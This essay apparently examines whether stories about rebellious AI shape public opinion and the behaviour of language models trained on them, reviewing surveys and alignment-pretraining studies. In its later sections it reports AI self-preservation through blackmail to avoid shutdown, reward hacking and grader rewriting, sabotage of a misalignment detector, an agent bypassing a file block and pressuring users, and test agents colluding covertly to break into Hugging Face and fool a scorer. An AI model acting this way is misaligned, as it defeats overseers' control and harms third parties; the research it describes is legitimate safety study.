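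Garzón also claims that all of an AI system's internal objectives "are programmed in advance". That is wrong about language models, whose dispositions come largely from training and can surprise the people who trained them. He partly concedes this when he adds that whoever deployed the system is still responsible for unforeseen behaviour. But if a system can behave in unforeseen ways, its owners may fail to control it even when they intend to, and transferring it to better owners would not be enough.

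The novel supports neither side of this quarrel. Elisabeth Bronfen, a literary scholar in Zurich, thinks Shelley sympathises with the Creature as the helpless result of Victor's careless hubris. A reader can agree with her and still want someone to stop the Creature before he kills Elizabeth.

Some columnists already combine the monster story with criticism of the people who make AI. In *Kim bu Frankenstein?* ("Who is this Frankenstein?"), a column in Cumhuriyet, a Turkish writer stands before the Creature's statue in Geneva and compares AI to a newborn child that becomes what people feed it. The writer also complains that the technology is at the mercy of a handful of billionaires, and accuses Elon Musk's company of deliberately switching off a safeguard on its chatbot, Grok. Columns like this cannot show whether the story usually leads readers to think about the makers.

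### What surveys and experiments have measured

The best-known survey of how these fears circulate is now several years old. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, in *Scary Robots* (2019), questioned 1,078 members of an online panel, weighted to represent the population of the United Kingdom. Those who had heard of AI rated eight short statements about what it might do, four meant as hopes and four as fears. Three of the fears roughly match the plots of Forster and Čapek:

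| What AI might do | Closest story | Had heard the idea | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace the need for them | "The Machine Stops", *R.U.R.* | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Cater to people so well that they prefer it to human company | "The Machine Stops" | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than people | *R.U.R.* | 44% | 45% | 30% |

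The match is loose because the last statement doesn't mention a revolt, and Cave and colleagues admit that the wording of the other two overlapped. Even so, dependence on machines worried people at least as much as powerful machines did. That is a little surprising if the public's fear comes from killer robots in films.

The survey provides little evidence of where the fears came from. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, 25% of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Every specific work they named was a film or television series. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* came up six times and *The Terminator* twice, and nobody named Shelley, Forster or Čapek. The researchers did not compare people who had seen such films with people who had not, so their results cannot show even a correlation between fiction and fear.

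About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When asked why, some blamed companies that "will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". This bears on Garzón's objection, because at least some people who had just read about computers becoming more powerful than us were still thinking about the computers' owners.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran a more direct test, published in 2018. As they explain in Good Authority, a political science site, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Some people read about "killer robots" instead of autonomous weapons. Half the sample gave their opinion of the weapons after answering questions about which science fiction films and series they had seen, and the other half gave it before.

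Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had watched a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and this difference was larger among those who had just answered the questions about films.

The link between heavy viewing and opposition is a correlation, and people who choose to watch a lot of science fiction may also differ in other ways, perhaps by thinking more about technology in general. The researchers controlled the order of the questions, so the stronger reaction among heavy viewers is better evidence that a reminder of the films had an effect, though it comes from a small group within the sample.

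Young and Carpenter's experiment does not quite show that films about evil AI have no measurable effect on most people, though they suggest this may be so. With 500 people in each half and opinion about evenly divided, chance alone could produce a gap of around six percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect. The comparison group had also grown up with *The Terminator*, so the experiment tested the effect of a reminder, which may add little to a story that everyone already knows.

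Recent experiments have mostly moved away from fiction. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, for instance, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied a weapon's autonomy and measured Americans' trust in it and whom they blamed for civilian deaths. The most useful recent work here is a set of three experiments by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, with about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits.

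The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with. This counts against the idea that frightening stories draw attention away from real problems. It does not fully answer Garzón, because people can care about biased software without wanting to limit the power of the company that sells it. The finding also may not apply to novels, since a headline takes seconds to read and has no character like Victor for the reader to blame.

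None of these studies tests how the three works affect readers. A proper test would have to assign people at random to read, say, the chapters in which Victor abandons the Creature, the chapter in which he destroys the female, or something unrelated. It would then ask them, preferably some weeks later, what they think of AI and who should be held responsible for it. The first two groups might well form different views, since one would have read about a negligent maker and the other about a threat to humanity.

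### Why Japan may be different

If stories shape attitudes, countries with different stories should have different attitudes. Nevejans used this argument in her study for the European Parliament, although she had warned against basing law on fiction. She traced a Western fear of robots to the Golem and later tales of creations that escape control, and claimed that people in the Far East do not share it. She attributed the difference to the post-war Japanese manga *Astro Boy*, whose robot hero is lovable, and to the Shinto idea that objects have souls. She therefore advised legislators to avoid the term "smart robot" because it might alarm the public.

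Attitudes to AI do differ between countries. In their survey, Cave and colleagues found that only 11% of British respondents were excited by the idea of AI as a perfect friend, while 30% were concerned. They report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about the idea. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea.

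It is much less clear that stories are the reason. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, so Japan has had the play for almost as long as Britain has. *Astro Boy* also resembles *Frankenstein*. A scientist builds the robot to replace his dead son and then sells him to a circus because he does not grow, but the robot stays kind. South Korea has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, so many Koreans may be judging robots by the ones they know rather than by stories.

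## How stories about rebellious AI affect the models trained on them

Researchers can study how stories about AI affect a language model by changing the text it is trained on. Several groups have done so since 2025 to test self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI as behaving badly. Nobody has run a similar experiment on people by assigning them at random to read *Frankenstein* and then asking them about AI.

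The proposed mechanism begins in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. If an engineer in a story tells a ship's computer that he will switch it off tonight, the model has to learn what computers in such stories usually do to predict the next paragraph well. If they resist in 600 out of 1,000 stories, a model that has learned this pattern will make the computer resist in about 60% of its continuations of a new story of the same kind. Essays and news reports can have a similar effect, because a model can learn a general claim about AI systems and act on it in a conversation where nobody mentions it.

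A pretrained model can continue a text in almost any character's voice. In post-training, developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. If hardly any of their example conversations involve the assistant being switched off, post-training may do little to change how the model responds in that situation. When someone later tries to switch the assistant off, the model may fall back on what it learned from stories about rebellious AI.

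Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, set out the hypothesis in a March 2025 essay. He was thinking mainly of blog posts in which safety researchers predict that powerful models will have bad goals, and less of novels. He worried that training on such posts could give a model those goals and teach it how to get around the measures meant to control it. He asked for experiments before any large change to training, and he told Transformer for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

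In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that models train on many science fiction stories about AI rebelling, and that this could shape their expectations about their own behaviour "in a way that causes them to rebel against humanity". He lists this among several odd ways training might go wrong, including a model concluding that it is in a video game whose goal is to defeat every other player. He also suggests that a model might seek power because it has picked up a power-hungry personality from fiction, without reasoning that power would help it reach some further goal. The old stories would be part of the cause of this danger, which would differ from instrumental convergence.

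### Training models on different text

The most direct test so far is *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which compared four language models that differed only in how much their training text discussed AI and how it portrayed AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

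One model got ordinary web text. For another, a filter removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human beings negatively, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two models each got the ordinary text plus a set of documents written by other AI models, which made up about 1% of the total. One set described AI systems facing a high-stakes choice and behaving badly, and the other described AI systems behaving well. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, film summaries and passages of science fiction.

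Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action that would help an AI pursue almost any goal. In one, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. About two-thirds of the questions came from articles and similar sources and had matching synthetic documents. The others came from a textbook and had none, so they test whether the effect spreads to new situations. The table gives the share of questions on which each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training.

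| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The text clearly made a difference, but the evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the evidence that good examples help. Extra bad examples raised the rate at which the model picked the misaligned action from 45% to 51%, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and they had no effect on the textbook questions. The filtering result is better evidence of harm, since removing the discussion of AI lowered both scores considerably. But the filter removed news and technical writing along with fiction, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing stories.

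Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, using about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on extra bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the bad examples only late in training, some of the harmful effect remained after post-training.

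The models are small and were tested on multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer might still act differently when it has real tools. Each version was trained only once because training is expensive, so the results don't show how much identical runs would differ by chance. This uncertainty matters for a rise of six points but very little for a fall from 45% to 9%.

An earlier experiment at Anthropic tested whether describing bad behaviour can teach it to a model without any demonstration. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, or scoring well on a task by violating its intent. For example, a model asked for a favourable phone review might hide the reported faults. In 2025 they continued training several pretrained models, each on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described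 Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never reward hacking.

In the largest model, the first set raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a smaller model, the first set raised it from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. One of the other models showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues do not know why. The most blatant cheating they tested was rewriting the code that graded a programming exercise. Haiku attempted this in 0.09% of cases after the first set, compared with 0.02% without it. Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst effects, though small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained.

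The model was trained on a very large amount of this material, with about 150 million tokens of documents describing Claude as a cheat. These documents also named the model itself, which Frankenstein does not.

### OpenAI's attempt to repeat the result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a much more capable model, similar in size to OpenAI's commercial model o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AI behaving well, another on the same number about AI behaving badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The tasks were mostly mathematics, programming and reasoning, and they included no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effect.

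On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the order the hypothesis predicts, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. When the models used tools, for example on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. In several conversation tests, training on either kind of document gave better results than training on neither. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on stories of bad AI did best.

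OpenAI suggests that both kinds of documents may have helped by making the topic of misalignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. If so, even a story about a murderous robot could improve a model's behaviour. But OpenAI used only one set of documents and added them after pretraining, so it is still unclear whether a large amount of such text during pretraining would have a stronger effect.

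The documents about good AI did improve behaviour in one of OpenAI's tests, where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. This was the only conversation test on which behaviour did not improve during reinforcement learning. Perhaps the documents mattered there because later training had not dealt with the situation, though a single exception among so many tests could also be chance.

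### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail test

Anthropic had made that kind of test famous in 2025. Its paper *Agentic Misalignment* describes a simulation in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a supervisor to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model has the goal of serving American interests and reads in the company's email that an executive called Kyle plans to wipe it. Other emails reveal that Kyle is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and models from other developers sometimes did the same.

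A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Anthropic might have rewarded bad behaviour by mistake while training the model to be helpful and harmless, or the behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks. The paper favours the third, that safety training had left a gap. This training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so it did not teach Claude how to act when working alone with tools. The researchers think that in the test the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as its pretraining text would suggest. They add that it most likely learned what to expect of AI from science fiction.

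A related test checked this by changing the AI's name in a scenario where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, and so had less effect when the AI had another name.

Researchers generated stories about AI characters who behave in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a modest number of them reduced misbehaviour, and a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of training on the constitution documents persisted through further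 reinforcement learning.

This need not contradict OpenAI's result, because the two experiments used different training afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm, which encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code, which did nothing to reinforce any good behaviour the model had learned. On these results, stories about well-behaved AI may be more useful as preparation for safety training than as a replacement for it.

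Anthropic claimed more in public than its evidence showed. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company tracing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The success of the added stories doesn't show this, because good examples might help regardless of what caused the problem. The scenario with Kyle is also a familiar thriller plot, and the model could have learned the behaviour from the many human characters in pretraining text who blackmail people to save themselves. Telling these explanations apart would require pretraining a capable model without stories about AI and giving it the same test, which Kutasov and colleagues did not do.

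### Do rewards explain the behaviour better?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks pretraining text has only a minor influence. Critics had told the group that publishing a scenario about AI takeover might help cause a takeover. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that Claude's training text contains plenty of both good and bad robots, yet Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. When Claude misbehaves, for instance by flattering users, the group thinks this usually reflects what developers rewarded. It expects companies to do far more reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, which could teach a model to pursue success and power regardless of what it learned from stories.

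Its example is a programming assistant on the platform Replit. Users told the assistant not to edit an important file, but it did so anyway because that was the easiest way to finish the task. When Replit blocked its access, it wrote a separate script to get round the block and then tried to persuade users to make the change themselves. If the assistant's training had rewarded finished tasks, that would be enough to explain this behaviour without any influence from novels about rebellion.

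If rewards cause a behaviour, it should become more common as reinforcement learning goes on, even if the pretraining text stays the same. Changing the text should change the behaviour if the text is the cause, even with the same rewards. Tice and colleagues tested this second prediction in small models and found an effect. Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training and found that the rate of blackmail fell slightly and then levelled off. This is evidence against rewards causing the blackmail, at least in the part of the training that Anthropic reproduced.

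The best evidence for the reward explanation comes from another Anthropic study, published in November 2025. Researchers let a model learn reward hacking in programming tasks, and it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model deliberately built a weak version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human ratings made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

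However, the same study found that pretraining affected what the model learned from rewards. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports that when the researchers changed one line of the model's instructions to say that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers hypothesise that the model had learned from pretraining text that cheating goes with other bad conduct, so rewarding cheating also encouraged that conduct unless the instructions permitted cheating. Hu and colleagues found a similar interaction. Post-training had suppressed the effects of their documents, but in a simple setting that rewarded cheating, models trained on the documents about a cheating Claude went on to reason about maximising reward far more often than the other models.

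On present evidence, rewards probably explain most cheating on programming tasks, while the blackmail comes more from pretraining and gaps in safety training. Neither finding is strong evidence about the effect of science fiction in particular, because a model could learn that cheats tend to be bad people from other text, such as crime reports and school stories.

### Filtering the text or adding better stories

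In Tice and colleagues' study, removing harmful text from the training data helped much less than adding good examples to unfiltered data. Doing both reduced misaligned answers to article questions to about 4%. Adding documents is also easier than filtering, because developers can do it near the end of training without building a new model from the start. The added documents lowered the models' average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

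Filtering can also deprive models of knowledge about AI risk that people want them to have. A model that advises a legislator or helps test another system for deception needs to know how AI can deceive. It may also need this knowledge to behave well itself. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of their examples of good behaviour, the AI considers the harmful action and then rejects it, while a filtered model has hardly encountered such a choice. A commenter discussing *Alignment Pretraining* on the forum LessWrong guesses that filtering makes models better behaved at first but has harmful side effects, because the effect of training on an action depends on what the action means to the model.

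Filtering can also fail because a model can infer a harmful character from training examples that each look harmless, as the AI researcher Owain Evans explains in an interview summarised by Qureshi. Removing every story about a murderous computer would not prevent this. Tice and colleagues still think it may be worth filtering a few narrow subjects, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help a model notice when it is unobserved.

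Another suggestion is to write less about the danger. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post prompted by Hu and colleagues' findings, recommends limiting public discussion of threats that are especially new or catastrophic, while sharing others openly. The AI Futures Project answers that one more scenario would be a tiny share of the text on which models train, and that companies can clean their own data. It also thinks that anyone who has to worry about what a superintelligent system reads has already failed to make it safe. Making systems safe regardless of what they read seems like the right goal, but companies are releasing models now without a method that guarantees good behaviour, so easy partial improvements are still worth having.

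It is less clear which kind of added story works. Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind AI, such as a loyal companion in *Huckleberry Finn*. The rewritten novels did much worse than the short documents about AI making high-stakes choices. They averaged nearly 170,000 tokens each, mostly about scenery and other characters. Anthropic's most carefully written stories averaged about 2,500 tokens and described how the AI character reached its decisions. The models and tests also differed, so length may not be the reason, but a long novel does seem an inefficient way to teach a model how to behave.

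Tice and colleagues also gave the good character a made-up label instead of calling it an AI, then told the model it was that character. In principle, developers could then keep all the stories about rebellious AI in the training text, because none of them would be about the character the model plays. The resulting model did better than the ordinary model but worse than the one trained on targeted documents.

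OpenAI raises the possibility that all such training may teach models to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Stories in which an AI resists the temptation to deceive its makers look a lot like the scenarios researchers use to test for deception. A model that scores better after reading them could therefore be behaving better or just recognising the test more often.

### Shelley, Forster and Čapek in the training text

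No study isolates the effect of *Frankenstein*, "The Machine Stops" or *R.U.R.* on a language model. The experiments changed whole categories of training text or added newly written documents.

One copy of a book would be very unlikely to have a measurable effect. *Frankenstein* is roughly 100,000 tokens long, so one copy makes up about 0.00002% of a training set of 500 billion. *Alignment Pretraining* used about 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in the pretraining stage, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the novel, and even that much text about bad AI raised misaligned answers by only six points. The web does contain many copies of *Frankenstein*, along with study guides, film reviews and columns that compare AI companies to Victor. The columns may matter more than the novel because they make the connection to AI explicit. Shelley never calls the Creature a machine, so a model that learned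 about him only from her text might not connect him with an AI assistant.

The mechanism also predicts that the three works would teach a model different lessons. *R.U.R.* is the most likely to teach it that artificial workers revolt, while the most obvious lesson of "The Machine Stops" for an AI assistant would be to avoid making people helpless. *Frankenstein* might teach a model that a badly treated creation takes revenge, and a model with no grievance of its own could learn to imitate one from the Creature's speeches.

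## What a story can show about AI, and where the analogies mislead

A story can influence a legislator or a language model without being evidence of anything. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) reports that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They did not believe the films, but they talked about the nuclear war in the Terminator series as if it had happened on another planet much like ours, so that one could ask whether it would happen here too. Fictional evidence is a story treated as an observed case from which one can generalise.

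Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a fictional character as evidence. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has very advanced equipment but does not seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that neither the character nor the hardware existed. The example showed only that Vinge had chosen to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to forecasting.

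In *Frankenstein*, rejection makes the Creature violent, but Shelley was free to write a Creature who forgave everyone, whatever would happen in reality. The novel shows what an intelligent writer found plausible in 1818, which is some evidence about neglected children but very little about software.

Yudkowsky thinks stories also do damage earlier, when people decide which possibilities to discuss. He measures how far they have narrowed the possibilities in bits, where each bit answers a yes-or-no question that halves what remains. If it takes 100 bits to specify a future like the one in *The Matrix*, someone who starts by asking whether that future will happen has skipped about 98 of them. The figures are illustrative, but the habit is common. A columnist who asks whether AI will turn on us like Frankenstein's monster has already left out gradual disempowerment and the chance that nothing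 much goes wrong.

The claim that an author can never say "I don't know" is overstated, because Forster leaves open whether the Machine means any harm when it drags Kuno back underground. But he had to decide whether the Machine stops, and could not give that a probability of 30%.

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already described a related distortion, the good-story bias. Bostrom argues that if people get their sense of what is realistic partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the probability of disasters that make a good plot. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Audiences would rather watch heroes fight off robots, though sudden extinction may be much more probable.

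The endings of all three works show this bias. The Creature explains himself to Walton over Victor's body, Kuno and Vashti find each other in time to talk, and Alquist survives to bless the new couple. Each work ends with someone who understands the disaster and can put it into words, but a real disaster may leave no such person.

Bostrom corrects for the good-story bias by moving some probability from exciting scenarios to dull ones. He adds that this might raise the total probability of extinction, because it accounts for disasters that would make dull stories. So the bias is a reason to doubt a robot uprising in particular, but not to think that AI is safe.

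### Why detail persuades

A detailed story is more convincing than a bare claim, although each added detail makes it less likely to be true. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in a 1983 paper. In July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations.

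An invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more probable than a suspension, because every case of the first is also a case of the second. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to believe.

Novels and plays are full of such reasons. In *R.U.R.* someone discovers a living substance, someone else makes it cheap, industry buys the Robots, births fall, and so on until the siege. Each step makes the next one understandable, so a reader's confidence may rise as the plot goes on. As an illustration, suppose a plot has ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is

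0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%, even though every single step was a good bet.

People can easily misuse this calculation to dismiss any warning they dislike. The steps of a plot are seldom independent. If the first has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole sequence has a chance of about 50%. There may also be several routes to the same disaster. If there are five unrelated routes, each with an 11% chance, the chance of at least one happening is about 43%. Detail therefore lowers the probability of the exact plot much more than that of the ending. The same arithmetic applies to Čapek's play and the month-by-month scenario in *AI 2027*, so a sceptic who finds one step of the scenario unlikely has not shown that its outcome is unlikely.

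### How hindsight makes prophets

People call Forster a prophet because they read him after video calls arrived. In a survey of biases that affect judgements about global risks, Yudkowsky (2008) describes hindsight bias, the tendency to rate an event as much more predictable after learning that it happened. Selection makes this bias worse with old stories, because people keep citing the ones that came true, while hardly anyone now cites Lionel Britton's *Brain* as a warning.

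Suppose writers published 200 stories about future machines and each story had a 5% chance of matching later events by luck. About ten of the stories would look prescient, even though none of the writers knew what was coming.

Real insight would make a difference, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose ten of the 200 writers understood where things were heading, and each therefore had a 50% chance of a match. They would produce about five matching stories, while luck would produce nine or ten among the other 190. A story that seems to have come true would then have about a one in three chance of being by a writer with insight. That is higher than the one in twenty chance for a story chosen at random, but the match would still more likely be due to luck.

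Forster's story matches the present in several ways, including its video calls, second-hand ideas and distaste for meeting anyone. But these details all follow from one idea, that people might live apart and communicate through a machine, so they should not count as separate successes. Forster also put long-distance travellers in airships and most of humanity underground. Readers tend to treat those parts as scenery and the video calls as prediction, though nothing in the text supports that distinction. A fair test would involve listing the story's claims before comparing any of them with the world, and counting the misses.

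### Dismissing a risk as science fiction

Critics of AI risk often make the opposite error, treating a danger as unreal because it resembles a story. In September 2026 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, called warnings about human extinction "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had said on a podcast that he appreciated that many people grew up with science fiction but found it "not helpful", according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Nvidia CEO, Jensen Huang*.

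If 200 stories cover enough different disasters, nearly any real disaster will resemble one of them, so a danger's resemblance to a story is no better evidence against it than for it. More charitably, Ng may mean that the evidence for extinction is speculative. He accepts that AI brings real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wants engineers to concentrate on practical problems. That position is reasonable, but it makes the dispute one about evidence, to which his remark about fiction adds nothing.

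Huang's main complaint, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*, is that frightening stories discourage investment that could make AI safer. He may be right, but a warning can have bad effects and still be true. TechRadar agrees with Huang that current AI needs too much human guidance for people to lose control of it, a view that is hard to defend after the events of July 2026.

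The dismissal comes easily because people tend to treat the worst hazard they have experienced as the worst that can happen, as Yudkowsky notes in his survey. Dams make floods rarer, so people build on the flood plain, and the floods that do come are so much more destructive that the average yearly damage rises. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so the only pictures of it come from fiction and prophecy. Most people may well have met a new danger only in fiction, but that doesn't tell us how likely it is.

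People can use the word "magic", like "science fiction", to dismiss an argument about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalls that people used to respond to such arguments by saying the arguments would hold if someone could "magically" obtain billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies then obtained it by ordinary means. The objection was a guess about what investors would pay for, though it had sounded like an argument about what was possible.

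Some people now cite fiction's influence on AI as a reason not to worry. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a reader who dismissed the July incident because the model "was trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". Platformer replies that this should worry us more if it is true. That seems right, because a model that breaks into a company's servers does the same harm wherever it learned the behaviour.

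### Stories as thought experiments

A story can show that certain conditions could lead to a certain result, even though it is not evidence. Philosophers and physicists often use invented cases this way. In "The Machine Stops", for example, almost everyone dies even though the Machine need not want anything, so the story is a good answer to the claim that a machine cannot endanger people unless it wants something.

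The account of the collapse in "The Machine Stops" works only if each step is possible, and readers have to check the steps against what they know from outside the story. Skills do fade without practice, and a complaints procedure can hide a general fault. It is much less believable that a sudden silence would kill thousands of people who had lived with the Machine's hum since birth, but the collapse does not depend on this step, so readers can drop it. The remaining steps describe a possible sequence of causes, without showing how likely it is, and give readers a list of things to look for in a real system.

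The best-known success of this kind is *The World Set Free* (1914), in which H. G. Wells imagined aircraft dropping atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. When he thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later, he understood from Wells what it might mean, and he took steps to keep his patent secret. The novel was right about the general cause but badly wrong about the details, since Wells's bombs, unlike real ones, go on exploding for years. Szilard also needed physics, not the novel, to conclude that a chain reaction was possible. The example is chosen in hindsight, and we have no comparable record of novels that misled physicists.

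Reading many stories instead of picking one can reduce this problem. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy*, Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) interviewed technologists and science fiction writers and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works. They wanted to fill the gap between the familiar killer robot and the likely near-term effects of automation on policy and society. A large sample protects against choosing the one story that suits an argument, though not against biases that all storytellers share, such as the need for a plot.

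The political scientist Isabella Hermann doubts that fictional AI is usually about AI. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), she interprets the film *Ex Machina*, in which a female robot escapes from the man who built her, as a story about suppression and deception. In a longer article for the journal *AI & Society*, she argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not forecasting. The drama needs machines that resemble people, whether or not engineers can build them, and these machines generally stand for something else, such as oppressed people or the power of corporations. Someone who takes them literally will misunderstand both the technology and the story.

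Other critics agree with her about literal reading. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) considers it harmful and traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction. The novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, quoted in Elephant in the Lab, has suggested that the artificial intelligence we fear will take over is science itself, "collective, abstract, mechanical".

Hermann's argument fits *R.U.R.* well. Čapek's word for his artificial workers, "robot", comes from a Czech word for forced labour, and the managers talk about them much as many employers have talked about human workers. If the Robots stand for workers, the play's obvious moral is that employers should treat workers better. It would be a mistake to apply that moral to a chatbot just because both are called robots.

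A metaphor can still describe a real mechanism. Forster may have been attacking the comforts of 1909, but his account of how people come to depend on a system they cannot repair would apply to any system that supplies their needs. Heffernan's claim about origins is open to a similar reply, because an idea that began in fiction can later gain better support.

Hermann's objection therefore applies most strongly to the inner lives of fictional machines. An author gives a created being loneliness or resentment so that the audience will care about it, so its motives are the part of the plot least likely to be true of an AI system. The plot's account of what the makers did and what they failed to check is more likely to hold true.

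### A real case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that uses computer tools on its own. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a known software weakness to retrieve a hidden item of data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some of them turned out to be impossible.

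OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for each other, and between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Difficult tasks seem to have led to much of this, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

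According to METR, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. Fortune (2026) had reported in July, in one of the first accounts, that the models were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

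OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, but they broke into another company "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI puts it.

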